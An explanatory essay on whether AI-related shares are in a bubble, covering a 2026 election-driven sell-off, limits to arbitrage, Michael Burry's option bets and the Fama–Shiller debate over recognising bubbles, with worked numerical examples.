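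This explanation has two difficulties. First, Cohen and Frazzini found the longest delays at small companies, and no company has more people watching it than Nvidia. Second, if investors were belatedly recognising the truth on Thursday, prices should have stayed down, but a week later the Nasdaq had recovered about three-quarters of the day's loss. Good news about something else may have caused the recovery, and the index contains many companies that don't make chips. Still, the rebound looks more like the correction of a panic than like investors catching up with the facts.

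The remaining possibility is that the election made lenders and shareholders more nervous about paying for the build-out. The neoclouds, which depend most on borrowed money, had some of the worst falls. CoreWeave and Nebius had already lost at least half their value since 6 October. On Thursday the price of a five-year credit default swap on CoreWeave's debt, which insures against default, rose to a record. Nervous investors require a higher return, and even a small increase can lower share prices a lot. In the earlier valuation of Nvidia, raising the required return from 10 to 11 per cent lowers the share's value by 13 per cent, about as much as the share price fell, with no change to the data centre forecast. Since government bond yields hardly moved, the whole increase would have to be in the risk premium, the part of the return that pays investors for bearing risk.

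The record price of insurance against a CoreWeave default does not prove that fear of lending was the cause. A delay hurts an indebted company far more than a rich one, so CoreWeave's default risk should rise after bad news about permits even if lenders are no more nervous in general. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again. Nvidia's price fell by 12 per cent, but observers cannot tell how much of the fall came from a lower forecast of profits and how much from a higher required return.

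The most likely explanation combines the two. The election was a real surprise that justified most of Wednesday's moves and some of Thursday's. Because investors were already worried about debt, it also set off more selling than the lost data centres could explain. Inattention probably played a smaller part. This gives the bubble callers some support, though more for Storm's argument about borrowing than for his argument about slow construction.

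The episode can't show whether AI shares were too expensive on 3 November. If Hinojosa really had a 40 per cent chance of winning, Abbott had a 60 per cent chance, and AI shares would probably have risen if he had won. Forecasters who had sold because of the Texas ballot would then have looked foolish, even though their evidence was the same. A proper test would need many such votes, with the odds recorded in advance, to see whether AI shares fall more after bad results than they rise after good ones, adjusting for those odds. The 37 local measures don't count as 37 tests, because investors learned nearly all the results on the same night.

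## Can informed investors see a mispricing and leave it in place?

The trader who read the turbine maker's delivery times had an easy trade, because the price fell quickly and the trader did not need to find more money while waiting. The efficient-markets reply relies on trades like this to bring what investors know into prices. Economists call the costs and risks that hinder such trades "limits to arbitrage". Some of these limits could keep a price wrong for years even if many professionals know it is wrong.

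### A short sale that is right too late

Suppose an investor correctly believes that a $100 share is worth only $70. The investor borrows 1,000 shares through a broker and sells them for $100,000. The broker keeps that money and, under American rules, also requires a deposit (the margin) of another 50 per cent, or $50,000. After that, the investor's stake, which is the money in the account minus the cost of buying the shares back, must stay above 30 per cent of the shares' current value. Many brokers require a higher percentage. The lender of the shares also charges a fee, in this example 4 per cent a year.

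For six months the price does not move. Then it jumps overnight to $130, before sinking to $70 over the following year.

| | At the start | After 6 months | After 18 months, if the investor adds $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $130 | $70 |
| Fees so far | $0 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Investor's stake | $50,000 | $18,000 | $95,000 |
| Stake the broker requires | $50,000 | $39,000 | $21,000 |

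After the jump, the investor has to find another $21,000, usually within days. An investor who finds it ends up $24,000 ahead when the price later falls to $70. If the investor can't, the broker buys the shares back at $130, before that fall, and the investor loses $32,000.

Jumps of this size happen even to very large companies. Moadel (2026) reports in *Michael Burry and Elon Musk Disagree on NVIDIA* that Nvidia's shares were up 32 per cent during trading on 23 November 2026, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive after the board reversed its earlier decision. A short seller could not have foreseen this by researching transformers and substations.

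Investors can protect themselves by betting less relative to their capital. With the minimum deposit of $50,000, the broker asks for more money once the price passes about $115, ignoring fees. If they deposit $100,000 against the same 1,000 shares, the price can rise to about $154 before the broker asks for more. But each dollar of capital then supports only half as much short selling, so cautious investors do less to correct the price.

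### When other people's mistakes get bigger

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that other traders' mistakes can be a risk in themselves. Their model has two assets that pay exactly the same certain dividend for ever. One always costs $1. The other also ought to cost $1, but some of its buyers, the noise traders, misjudge what it will sell for in the next period. The informed traders know this, but they have to sell after one period too. The price is then

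P = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

Here μ is the proportion of noise traders, ρₜ is their current error, ρ\* is their average error, σ² measures how much the error varies, γ measures how much all traders dislike risk, and r is the dividend rate.

If half the traders are noise traders and r is 5 per cent, a passing burst of optimism that adds 20 cents to their usual error raises the price by about 10 cents. A lasting error of one cent raises it about as much, because every buyer expects to sell to people who will make the same mistake. The last term lowers the price to compensate traders for the risk that the noise traders will change their minds. So the price can differ from $1 even if the noise traders are right on average and the dividend carries no risk.

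The result depends on the informed traders having to sell soon. If they could wait for ever, they could buy the asset whenever it was too cheap, collect the dividends and ignore its later price. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explained why professional investors often can't wait. These investors mostly manage other people's money, and after a loss their clients may withdraw it because they can't tell a bad manager from a good one whose bet has not paid off yet.

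Suppose a fund with $100 million has sold $40 million of shares short. The price rises by half, so the fund loses $20 million, and nervous clients withdraw another $20 million. The fund now has $60 million, and its short position has also grown to $60 million. To bring the position back to 40 per cent of the fund, it has to buy $36 million of the shares its manager considers most overpriced, which pushes their price up further.

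Something close to this happened to Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, according to Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*. Tiger sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999, and the returns of its Jaguar fund suggest it also had a modest short position in them. As technology shares kept rising, clients left. In October Tiger doubled the wait for withdrawals from three months to six, but clients still withdrew about a quarter of Jaguar's assets in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. Soros Fund Management, meanwhile, had raised technology's share of its stock portfolio from under 20 per cent to about 60 per cent in one quarter, and its Quantum Fund attracted new money. Clients withdrew from Quantum too when the boom ended, but Soros fared better than Tiger.

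These two funds show how a manager can be right about a price and still lose the means to bet against it. They are only two examples, though, and Tiger's results also depended on the other shares it owned.

### When pessimists cannot sell

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (Miller, 1977) describes a different obstacle, which arises when investors disagree about a share's value and cannot sell short. For example, a company might have 250 shares and 1,000 potential investors, who can each buy one share. Their estimates of its value are spread evenly between $60 and $140, with an average of $100. The 250 most optimistic investors buy the shares, and the price settles at $120, the lowest estimate among them. The other 750 think the shares are overpriced, but they can only decline to buy.

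In Miller's account, the price can fall without any bad news. If the estimates narrow to between $80 and $120, the average is still $100 but the price drops to $110. If early shareholders sell another 250 shares, the price is only $100 even with the original spread of opinion. The account's weakness is that it needs the optimists to be rather naive. A sensible buyer would realise that pessimists can't trade, and would bid less.

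The example that best supports Miller requires no estimate of future profits. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, studied companies that sold part of a subsidiary and planned to give the rest to their own shareholders. On 2 March 2000 the network-equipment company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm, which made handheld computers. 3Com planned to give its shareholders about one and a half Palm shares for every 3Com share they held.

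Palm closed that day at $95.06. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.5 × $95.06, or about $143, even if the rest of 3Com was worthless. 3Com closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, was worth about minus $61 a share.

An investor could in principle buy one 3Com share, sell one and a half Palm shares short and wait for 3Com to hand over the Palm shares. But few Palm shares were available to borrow, and the fee reached about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, the investor in the earlier example would have paid about $52,500 in fees over 18 months to make $30,000, losing money even without a margin call. Put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price, were not a cheap alternative, because their prices already reflected the shortage of shares to borrow. The mispricing lasted about two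 months.

The defence that owners can always sell does not explain Palm's share price. Palm's buyers could have got the same shares for much less by buying 3Com, and evidently enough of them did not work this out. But only a twentieth of Palm's shares were on the market, so a small number of careless buyers could set the price.

### Why an informed investor might buy

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why informed investors might even prefer to hold an overpriced share, or buy more. In its model, professionals notice a bubble one after another, and none knows how many others have already noticed. The bubble bursts only when enough of them sell, so anyone who sells much earlier than the rest misses the last and often steepest part of the rise.

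Suppose a share rises 3 per cent a month more than cash but will lose 30 per cent when the bubble bursts. Holding it for another month is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash in that month is below 1 in 11, because a 10 in 11 chance of gaining 3 per cent balances a 1 in 11 chance of losing 30 per cent. Every professional investor may therefore keep the share even though they all agree it is overpriced.

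A widely watched event can lead traders to stop waiting and sell, even if it contains little real news, because they expect one another to sell on the same day. The Texas election may have had this effect, which would help explain why Thursday's selling went further than the lost data centres could justify. In the model, such a sell-off can also fail and prices can rebound, as the Nasdaq did the following week. Because the model allows both outcomes, it is hard to refute with a single episode.

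The technology boom of the late 1990s offers better evidence. Brunnermeier and Nagel collected the quarterly share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. In March 2000, at the peak, the managers had 31 per cent of their share portfolios in this group, which made up only 21 per cent of the market. The managers had raised the proportion from 16 to 29 per cent in the third quarter of 1999, just before prices nearly doubled.

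The managers' timing suggests that they did see the bubble, at least for individual shares. On average they owned 0.54 per cent of a technology company a quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40 per cent at the end of the quarter of the peak, and they kept selling afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5 per cent a quarter, while their other shares did no better than average.

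The regulatory filings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found that short selling had not offset the purchases. Even specialist short sellers, who managed only about 0.3 per cent of hedge fund money, did not start targeting technology shares in particular until after July 1999.

The sample covers only 12 quarters, so luck could explain some of the good timing. The funds owned just 0.3 per cent of American shares, too little to have sustained the boom alone. But larger investors behaved similarly. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) reports that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did until March 2000. The institutions then sold together while individuals bought faster, which is consistent with Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

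Many of the sophisticated traders were buying in this boom, which is awkward for the efficient-markets reply. Fama wrote in 1965 that such traders may make bubbles "burst before they really get under way", in a passage that Brunnermeier and Nagel quote in slides on their study.

### Michael Burry's bets

People often cite Michael Burry as an example of limits to arbitrage. His famous bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis lost a lot of money on paper before it paid off. In 2025 his fund, Scion Asset Management, bet against Nvidia and the software company Palantir.

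Burry's main argument was that the large cloud companies were overestimating in their accounts how long they would use their chips. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so a $60 billion purchase reduces profits by $10 billion a year if they expect six years of use, but by $20 billion if they expect three. He estimated that the cloud companies could understate their costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to CP24's *Investor Michael Burry of ‘Big Short’ fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* (2025). Quartz reported that he later wrote of "supply-side gluttony".

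None of this depends on a shortage of power, but Duprey (2025), in *Is Michael Burry Shutting His Fund*, linked Burry's bets to power limits and construction delays, which had led CoreWeave to cut its forecast for the year. If data centres open late, there will be less of the oversupply that worried Burry.

A filing published on 3 November 2025 listed Scion's holdings as of 30 September. It had put options on 1 million Nvidia shares, worth about $187 million, and 5 million Palantir shares, worth $912 million. In an earlier filing, Scion had said its puts might protect other holdings against a fall. Fortune (2025) noted that the new filing did not include this statement, which made the new puts look like outright bets.

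The combined $1.1 billion was the value of the underlying shares, though many reports treated it as the size of Burry's bet. Sherwood News (2025) later corrected its article on this point. Burry had paid $1.84 a share for the Palantir puts, or about $9.2 million, according to Particle.news' *Michael Burry Deregisters Scion Asset Management, Halting 13F Disclosures*. That was about 6 per cent of the $155 million that Scion managed in March 2025. The puts let him sell at $50 until 2027. Palantir cost about $182 at the end of September, so it would have had to fall by almost three-quarters for him to break even if he held the puts to expiry. The Nvidia puts reportedly let him sell at $110 until December 2027, about 40 per cent below the price at the time.

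Unlike the short seller in the example, Burry could lose no more than he had paid for his puts and would never face a margin call. According to Stocktwits' *‘The Big Short’ Burry Adds Nvidia Puts, Buys GameStop, JD.com, Alibaba*, he later gave this limit on his losses as one reason for preferring puts to short selling. But a put usually loses value as its expiry date approaches, so its owner loses money by being early even if the share price does not change.

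Burry was apparently already closing the fund when the filing appeared. A letter dated 27 October, which The Deep Dive describes as unverified, told investors that he would return their money by the end of the year and complained that his estimate of value was not in sync with the markets. Scion's registration with the American regulator ended on 10 November. Burry then started a newsletter, Cassandra Unchained, where he gave another motive for closing the fund. Compliance rules for fund managers had "effectively muzzled" him, according to Webull's *I Paid for Michael Burry’s New $400 Substack*.

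Neither explanation mentions clients demanding their money back, and the Palantir puts cost too little to have ruined the fund. Burry's case is therefore less like Tiger's than people suppose. He seems to have left because he no longer wanted to manage other people's money in such a market.

The shares at first moved in his favour. By 25 November 2025 Palantir had fallen 21 per cent from its peak earlier that month, and Nvidia had fallen about 20 per cent from its late-October peak. Both then recovered much of the loss, and Nvidia ended the year at about $186, almost exactly its price on 30 September.

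In 2026 Burry traded for himself and changed his positions often. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Sells Nvidia Puts Days After Opening a Long Position* (2026) reported in September that he had sold Nvidia puts expiring in December because they were losing value too quickly, but was still betting against Oracle and CoreWeave. In mid-November he doubled his puts on the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, and compared its October high with March 2000 (Tiarsmith (2026), in *Behold the Bull-Trap*).

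Nvidia's shares then jumped on 23 November. Burry had already cut his Nvidia puts by 75 per cent, according to *Michael Burry Cuts Nvidia Puts by 75% Before Stock's 31% Rally* (Mark, 2026). He also owned call options, which gain value when a share rises, and the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“大空头”突然转向* (2026) that these had doubled in value by 26 November. By then he had sold his remaining Nasdaq 100 puts, kept puts only on Palantir and the insurer MetLife, and called himself almost entirely "long", meaning he would gain if prices rose. He still thought Nvidia was overpriced in the long run and planned to bet against it again when it approached $200.

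That plan implies that Nvidia was below $200 even after rising 31 per cent, so it was below about $153 before the jump. Someone who shorted it at $187 in September 2025 would have been at least 18 per cent ahead after almost 14 months, before fees, and would then have lost much of that gain in a day. Burry did better by trading in and out. But when a trader buys calls on a share he considers too expensive, he does nothing to bring its price down.

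### Which AI shares are hard to correct?

Defenders of market efficiency can fairly reply that Nvidia's shares are much easier to borrow than Palm's were. Nearly all of them are on the market, index funds and pension funds lend them readily, and the borrowing fee on shares like these is usually a fraction of 1 per cent a year. At 0.3 per cent, the fees in the short-sale example would fall from $6,000 to about $450. Miller's obstacle therefore hardly applies to Nvidia or the hyperscalers.

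An even simpler reply is that pessimists who already own the shares can sell them without borrowing or margin. This is a good argument, because professionals own a large part of every big technology company. It is weaker for managers whose clients compare them with an index. If Nvidia made up 7 per cent of the index, a manager who owned none would have fallen about 2.2 percentage points behind on 23 November alone. For such a manager, leaving Nvidia out carries some of the risks of a short sale, including losing clients.

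The remaining obstacles do apply to the largest companies. Their prices can move a long way before returning to value, and no single investor is big enough to push them back. Scion's entire $155 million was about a thirty-thousandth of Nvidia's $4.5 trillion market value. Informed investors may also wait for one another, especially if they expect a shortage to hurt profits only in 2028. These obstacles could delay a correction, but they do not create the mispricing, so a bubble caller still has to show that enough other investors are too optimistic.

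Defenders of efficient markets can also fall back on a weaker claim, that nobody can reliably make money from the mispricing. Palm is consistent with this claim, since its price was plainly wrong yet few people could profit from it. But the weaker claim doesn't support the inference from "investors know about the turbine queue" to "the price allows for it". Someone who makes only this claim can still tell a bubble caller not to expect easy money from short selling, but can't use the price to show that the caller is wrong about value.

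Neoclouds are easier to misprice. Because they are younger companies, founders and early backers may hold many of the shares, which leaves fewer for short sellers to borrow. Their prices also swing more, so a short seller needs more spare cash. And because they have borrowed so much, investors can disagree widely about how much will be left for shareholders. In Miller's account, such disagreement raises the price when short selling is difficult.

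Pessimists can bet against neoclouds, however. Burry was betting against CoreWeave in September 2026, and others can buy insurance against a default on its debt. CoreWeave's and Nebius's shares had collapsed by early November, so any obstacles to short selling did not keep their prices high for long. Pessimists have fewer ways to bet against AI companies that are still private, because there is no public market for selling their shares short. Those are among the companies where Wang and Chen found bubble-like pricing.

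## Can a bubble be recognised before it bursts?

Limits to arbitrage explain how a wrong price can persist, but anyone calling a bubble still needs a way to tell that the price is wrong. Eugene Fama has argued for decades that nobody can do this reliably until prices have fallen.

### Fama's challenge

Eugene Fama said that "a bubble has to be something with a predictable ending", according to Chief Investment Officer's *You Can't Spot a Bubble, So Don't Even Try, Says Eugene Fama*. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he found "no reliable evidence that stock market price declines are ever predictable", as quoted in Alpha Architect's *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable?*

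The late 1990s are his best example. In December 1996 both Shiller and Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that American shares looked too expensive. Prices then doubled. They crashed after 2000, but at its low in October 2002 the S&P 500 was still slightly above its level at the time of the warnings. An investor who sold in 1996 and bought back at the very bottom would have paid a little more than the selling price, and would have come out ahead only because of the interest earned in between. (The index did briefly fall below its 1996 level in March 2009, during a different crisis.)

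WABE's *What's A Bubble?* reports that Fama would be convinced if Shiller predicted the next ten bubbles, and that Shiller thinks he probably could if he lived long enough. Ten is a sensible number, because if each call had an even chance of being right by luck, only one forecaster in 1,024 would get all ten. Some forecaster could still manage it by luck, so the forecaster has to be chosen before the calls are made. In Joseph Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, Fama made the same point about Michael Burry and other famous investors. He said somebody can always find a theory to explain a success afterwards, so the only fair test is to write the theory down first and check it against what happens next.

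Fama accepts that prices are sometimes wrong. He told Walker that a crowd of buyers can push a share to the wrong price, as happened with the video-game retailer GameStop, but he regards such cases as exceptions that mostly involve small companies. He also accepts that momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a short time, violates market efficiency. Momentum does not support bubble calls, however, because it is a reason not to bet against a rising price.

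### Ninety-nine right and one wrong

The economist Scott Sumner thinks that bubbles do not exist. In *99 Lead Balloons*, a 2023 Econlib post, he imagines that the economist Tyler Cowen calls 100 assets bubbles and that 99 of them quickly become worthless. The hundredth is Bitcoin, which Cowen did call a bubble when it cost $30. Sumner argues that someone who was wrong about the 99 but right about Bitcoin would still have shown better judgement than Cowen.

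The arithmetic is correct:

- $30 in each of the 100 assets costs $3,000.
- The 99 failures are worth nothing.
- The one bitcoin was worth nearly $30,000 when Sumner wrote.

An investor who ignored all of Cowen's warnings would have about ten times the original money after a decade, or about 26 per cent a year. One who shorted $30 of each asset instead would have gained $2,970 on the failures and lost $29,970 on Bitcoin.

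The investor needs the single winner to rise a hundredfold to break even, and about 260-fold to earn 10 per cent a year for ten years. A reader of the post objected that nobody knows beforehand which assets have that potential. Sumner conceded that his example was artificial and worked best if the 99 failures were as speculative as Bitcoin. He said he would be very impressed by 99 correct calls in a row on companies like Ford and Boeing.

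The argument therefore suits a portfolio of AI start-ups much better than Nvidia. Nvidia has a market value of $4.5 trillion, and a hundredfold rise would make it worth about four times the world's yearly output. But Sumner is right that counting correct calls is a poor way to judge a forecaster, because it ignores the size of the gains and losses.

### One test of two ideas

If AI shares returned only 6 per cent a year over the next decade, we would still need a standard of comparison to conclude that they had been too expensive at the start.

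The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) provides one. It relates the return that investors require from a share to its beta, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market:

required return = safe rate + beta × (expected market return − safe rate)

If the safe rate is 4 per cent, the expected market return is 9 per cent and AI shares have a beta of 1.4, investors require a return of 4 + 1.4 × (9 − 4) = 11 per cent on those shares. A return of 6 per cent would be 5 percentage points too low.

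However, perhaps investors never required 11 per cent. People who fear that AI will take their jobs might accept a low average return on AI shares, because those shares would do well if AI did take their jobs. In that case 6 per cent could be a fair return, and the starting price could have been right. The disappointing decade is evidence against market efficiency and the CAPM taken together, but does not show which of the two is false. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, which Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* also explains using market efficiency and the CAPM.

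Fama told Walker that he would never use the CAPM, and that testing any model of required returns takes a lifetime of data. This difficulty weakens the case for market efficiency as well as the case against it, because a wrong model of returns may make an efficient market fail a test, or let an inefficient one pass if the model's error and the market's cancel out.

Mispricing can be recognised without a theory of risk when two prices can be compared directly. 3Com, for example, was valued at less than the Palm shares it owned. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) consider such cases a much better test of market efficiency than bubbles. Neither side can apply this test to Nvidia, because there is no equivalent asset whose price would show what its shares should cost.

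### Why doubt can raise a price

High prices for a new technology can be rational even when a crash is quite likely. The finance professors Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed why in a series of papers on technology shares. Their argument starts from the effect of growth on value. If income grows at a constant rate g for ever and investors require a return of r, the price is

P = next year's income ÷ (r − g)

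Take r to be 10 per cent:

| Expected growth, for ever | Price, as a multiple of next year's income |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 8% | 50 |
| 2% or 8%, equally likely | 31.25 |

Average growth is 5 per cent in both the second and last rows, but uncertainty about growth raises the price by 56 per cent. Because growth compounds, the good outcome adds 30 to the multiple, while the bad one subtracts only 7.5.

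When investors find out which growth rate is the true one, the price will either rise 60 per cent to 50 times income or fall 60 per cent to 12.5. Buyers at 31.25 took a fair bet, but if growth turns out to be slow, the episode will look very much like a bubble in hindsight. The price may even have risen steeply before it fell. Suppose investors at first saw only a 10 per cent chance of fast growth, which makes the price 16.25 times income. Encouraging news then raised the chance to 50 per cent, and the price nearly doubled to 31.25. Then the technology disappointed and the price fell by 60 per cent, although investors had made no mistake at any stage.

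Pástor and Veronesi (2009), as summarised by Wang and Chen, added a second reason for a fall. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only the people who invested in it. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors cannot avoid the risk by spreading their money around, so they require a higher return. If the required return r rises from 10 to 11 per cent in the example, the multiple drops from 31 to 22 and the price falls by 29 per cent, although the technology's prospects have not changed.

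The argument is weaker when it assumes that growth lasts for ever, because a company whose income grows at 8 per cent a year indefinitely would eventually outgrow the economy. If growth of 2, 5 or 8 per cent lasts only 20 years and is followed by growth of 3 per cent, a certain 5 per cent gives a multiple of 17.6, and an even chance of 2 or 8 per cent gives 18.9. Uncertainty then adds 7 per cent to the price, compared with 56 per cent when the initial growth rates last for ever.

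Pástor and Veronesi's 2006 study of the Nasdaq assumed a limit on how long unusual profits could last. They concluded that the uncertainty needed to justify prices at the peak was high but plausible, and noted that it would also explain why technology shares were so volatile at the time. That volatility is a useful but weak check on their explanation, because a bubble would make prices volatile too. Nobody can directly observe uncertainty about distant growth, and an analyst who is free to choose its level can justify a wide range of prices.

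For AI, the physical limits matter most if they rule out the best outcomes. If the chance of 8 per cent growth fell from 50 to 40 per cent, the price would fall 12 per cent, from 31.25 to 27.5 times income. But to justify that lower chance, a forecaster would have to show that power or equipment will hold the industry back for decades, and a turbine queue that stretches to 2031 does not show this.

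### Do prices move too much?

Shiller's case against Fama began with a different kind of evidence. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), he went back over about a century of American data and calculated what shares would have been worth each year to somebody who knew all the later dividends. Call this hindsight value P\*. If the market price P is the best available forecast of P\*, then

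P\* = P + forecast error, and so variance(P\*) = variance(P) + variance(forecast error)

The second equation holds because the errors in a good forecast are unrelated to the forecast itself. Since a variance cannot be negative, prices should vary less than hindsight values. The same is true of any sensible forecast, because someone who knows little will stay close to the average, and even a perfect forecaster's predictions will vary only as much as the outcomes.

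Shiller found that stock prices swung far above and below the values justified by the dividends later paid. Those values followed a fairly smooth path because dividends grew steadily. By his measures, prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

His calculation assumed that investors always require the same return. But as the valuation of Nvidia showed, a change of one percentage point in that return can move prices a lot without any news about dividends.

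Saying that prices are too volatile is another way of saying that expected returns vary over time, and the economist John Cochrane (2013) complained that Shiller's Nobel lecture ignored this. When prices are high compared with dividends, either dividends must grow quickly afterwards or returns must be low, unless prices keep rising faster than dividends for ever. Excess volatility means that dividends do not grow quickly enough, so returns must be low. Cochrane's essay *Eugene Fama* (2013) compares dividend yields with returns over the following seven years and shows that high prices have tended to come before poor returns.

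Fama and Shiller can agree on all this and still disagree about the reason. Investors may have known that returns would be low and accepted them because times were good and risk seemed bearable, or they may have been too optimistic. Survey evidence favours the second explanation. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) found that investors say they expect high returns after prices have risen, whereas under the first explanation they should expect low ones. But survey answers may differ from the beliefs on which people trade. Shiller (2014) called economists' lack of agreement on such questions "disconcerting".

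For someone deciding whether to buy or sell AI shares, the two accounts differ less in practice than in theory. Both imply that a very expensive market is likely to give poor returns over seven or ten years, but neither predicts when the poor returns will come, or whether the market will crash or stagnate for years.

### What followed earlier run-ups

Greenwood and colleagues took up Fama's challenge. They divided American shares into 48 industries and searched the years from 1926 to 2014 for any industry that had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a good five-year return, to leave out industries that were recovering from a slump. This gave 40 run-ups. They defined a crash as a fall of 40 per cent or more from any point in the two years after the run-up first met the test. Twenty-one of the 40 run-ups ended in a crash.

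They repeated the exercise with foreign industries from 1985 to 2014 and with larger and smaller run-ups:

| Minimum rise in two years | US run-ups | US crashes | Average US return relative to the market, next two years | Foreign run-ups | Foreign crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
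| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 51 | 67% |

In an ordinary two-year period, the chance of a crash was 14 per cent for an American industry and 24 per cent for a foreign one. A run-up is therefore a sign of higher crash risk. But Fama was right about average returns, at least for run-ups of up to 100 per cent, because an investor who bought after one did about as well as the market. Returns were lower after the largest run-ups, but there were so few of these that the difference could easily be due to chance.

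Average returns can hold up even when crashes are common, because some industries never crash. American health-care shares more than doubled in the two years to April 1978, then rose another 70 per cent in the next two. Industries that did crash usually rose before they did, by 30 per cent on average. Software shares met the test in March 1999. A year later they were 54 per cent higher, and a year after that they were 36 per cent below their March 1999 level. Someone who sold them short in March 1999 and held on for two years would have profited, but only after the kind of loss that Tiger's clients would not accept.

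The figures for 100 per cent run-ups are close to what we would expect from Pástor and Veronesi's argument. In the example with uncertain growth, half the buyers at 31.25 times income suffer a 60 per cent fall, yet buyers as a whole earn a fair return on average. So the crashes that follow run-ups do not by themselves show that investors were irrational.

Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything besides the price could distinguish the run-ups that crashed from the rest. They found it curious that Fama, who had distinguished three forms of market efficiency, judged bubbles only by past prices. Crashes were more likely when an industry's shares had become more volatile, when many of its companies were issuing new shares, when young companies had risen more than old ones, and when the price rise had accelerated. Several of these signs also predicted low returns, which is evidence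 Fama says does not exist. Heavy trading did not help to identify crashes, and neither did sales growth in the American data, although it had some value abroad. The American result weakens the defence of AI shares based on Nvidia's sales.

This is the best evidence against Fama, but there is not much of it. Eight of the 21 American crashes belong to just two episodes, the booms of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. The researchers also chose their warning signs after reading histories of those same booms. They tried to allow for this by correcting for the number of signs they tested, and at least five remained statistically significant. High volatility and share issues also predicted crashes in the foreign data, though many of the foreign run-ups were part of the same worldwide booms.

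In January 2026 Greenwood applied his signs of a bubble to AI for American public radio. He said that AI shares were expensive, though less so than shares at the peak of the dot-com boom, and that parts of the market had become more volatile, but that prices were not accelerating much. His verdict was "early bubble", though he warned that the signs were far from certain (Guo (2026), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*).

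By late November Nvidia no longer met even the first condition. Its shares had reached $147 in November 2024 and two years later, after their 31 per cent jump, were still below $200, a rise of at most 36 per cent. Nvidia is one company, not an industry, and some other chipmakers had risen much faster. Still, a forecaster who quotes the 53 or 80 per cent crash rate for AI has to say which shares have risen enough to qualify.

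William Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2016) makes booms look less dangerous. He looked at national stock markets that had doubled in a single year, using records from the start of the twentieth century onward. About one in ten later lost those gains, and a crash was only slightly more likely than usual.

The two studies measure different outcomes. A price might double from $50 to $100, rise to $160 and then fall 40 per cent to $96. Greenwood and colleagues would record a crash if this happened within two years. Goetzmann would not say that the market had given back its gains, and someone who bought at $100 would have lost only 4 per cent. A national market also contains many industries, some of which will keep their value when others collapse. Greenwood's figures are therefore the better guide to AI shares, while Goetzmann's are the better guide to returns for someone who owns the whole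 market.

### Tests for explosive prices

Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, points out that Fama's demand for a predictable fall leaves out rational bubbles, like the earlier example of investors who pay $20 above fundamental value because they expect the excess to be worth $22 a year later. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the excess vanishes, it must grow to $24.44 when it survives, because 0.9 × $24.44 = $22. Nobody could profit from predicting the fall, but while the bubble lasts the excess grows by 22 per cent a year, much faster than dividends normally do.

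Statisticians can look for growth of this kind. The usual test estimates how today's price depends on yesterday's:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + recent changes + noise

If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk, so a $1 rise stays in the price but does not lead to further rises. If δ is above 1, the rise grows over time. With a δ of 1.02, an extra $1 becomes $2 after 35 days. The researcher estimates δ from the first part of the data, then re-estimates it after adding each later day. The researcher dates the start of a bubble to when the estimate rises far enough above 1, and its collapse to when the estimate drops back.

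Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted this method to shares whose volatility changes over time. Older versions assume constant volatility and can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. Between 2022 and 2026, the older method flagged 11 of the 12 large technology and chip companies they examined. Theirs flagged six. They also dated the main episodes, going back before 2022 for Tesla:

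| Company or index | Period of explosive prices |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | from October 2025, continuing when the data ended in 2026 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | from September 2025, continuing |
| Micron | from October 2025, continuing |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Broadcom, Palantir, ASML, Meta | shorter or weaker episodes |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | no sustained episode |
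| Nasdaq index, 2020 to 2026 | none |

The dates are inexact, and some of the paper's figures give January to August 2024 for Nvidia instead. An ordinary random walk would exceed the threshold for a bubble about one time in ten, so one false alarm among 12 companies would not be surprising. When Sarkar and Wells calculated a margin of error for δ, only Micron's range lay wholly above 1, so a random walk remained possible for the other companies.

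The word "collapse" is also misleading. Nvidia's bubble supposedly collapsed by September 2024, but the shares reached $147 that November and cost $187 a year after the supposed collapse. The price had only stopped accelerating, which is all the test can detect.

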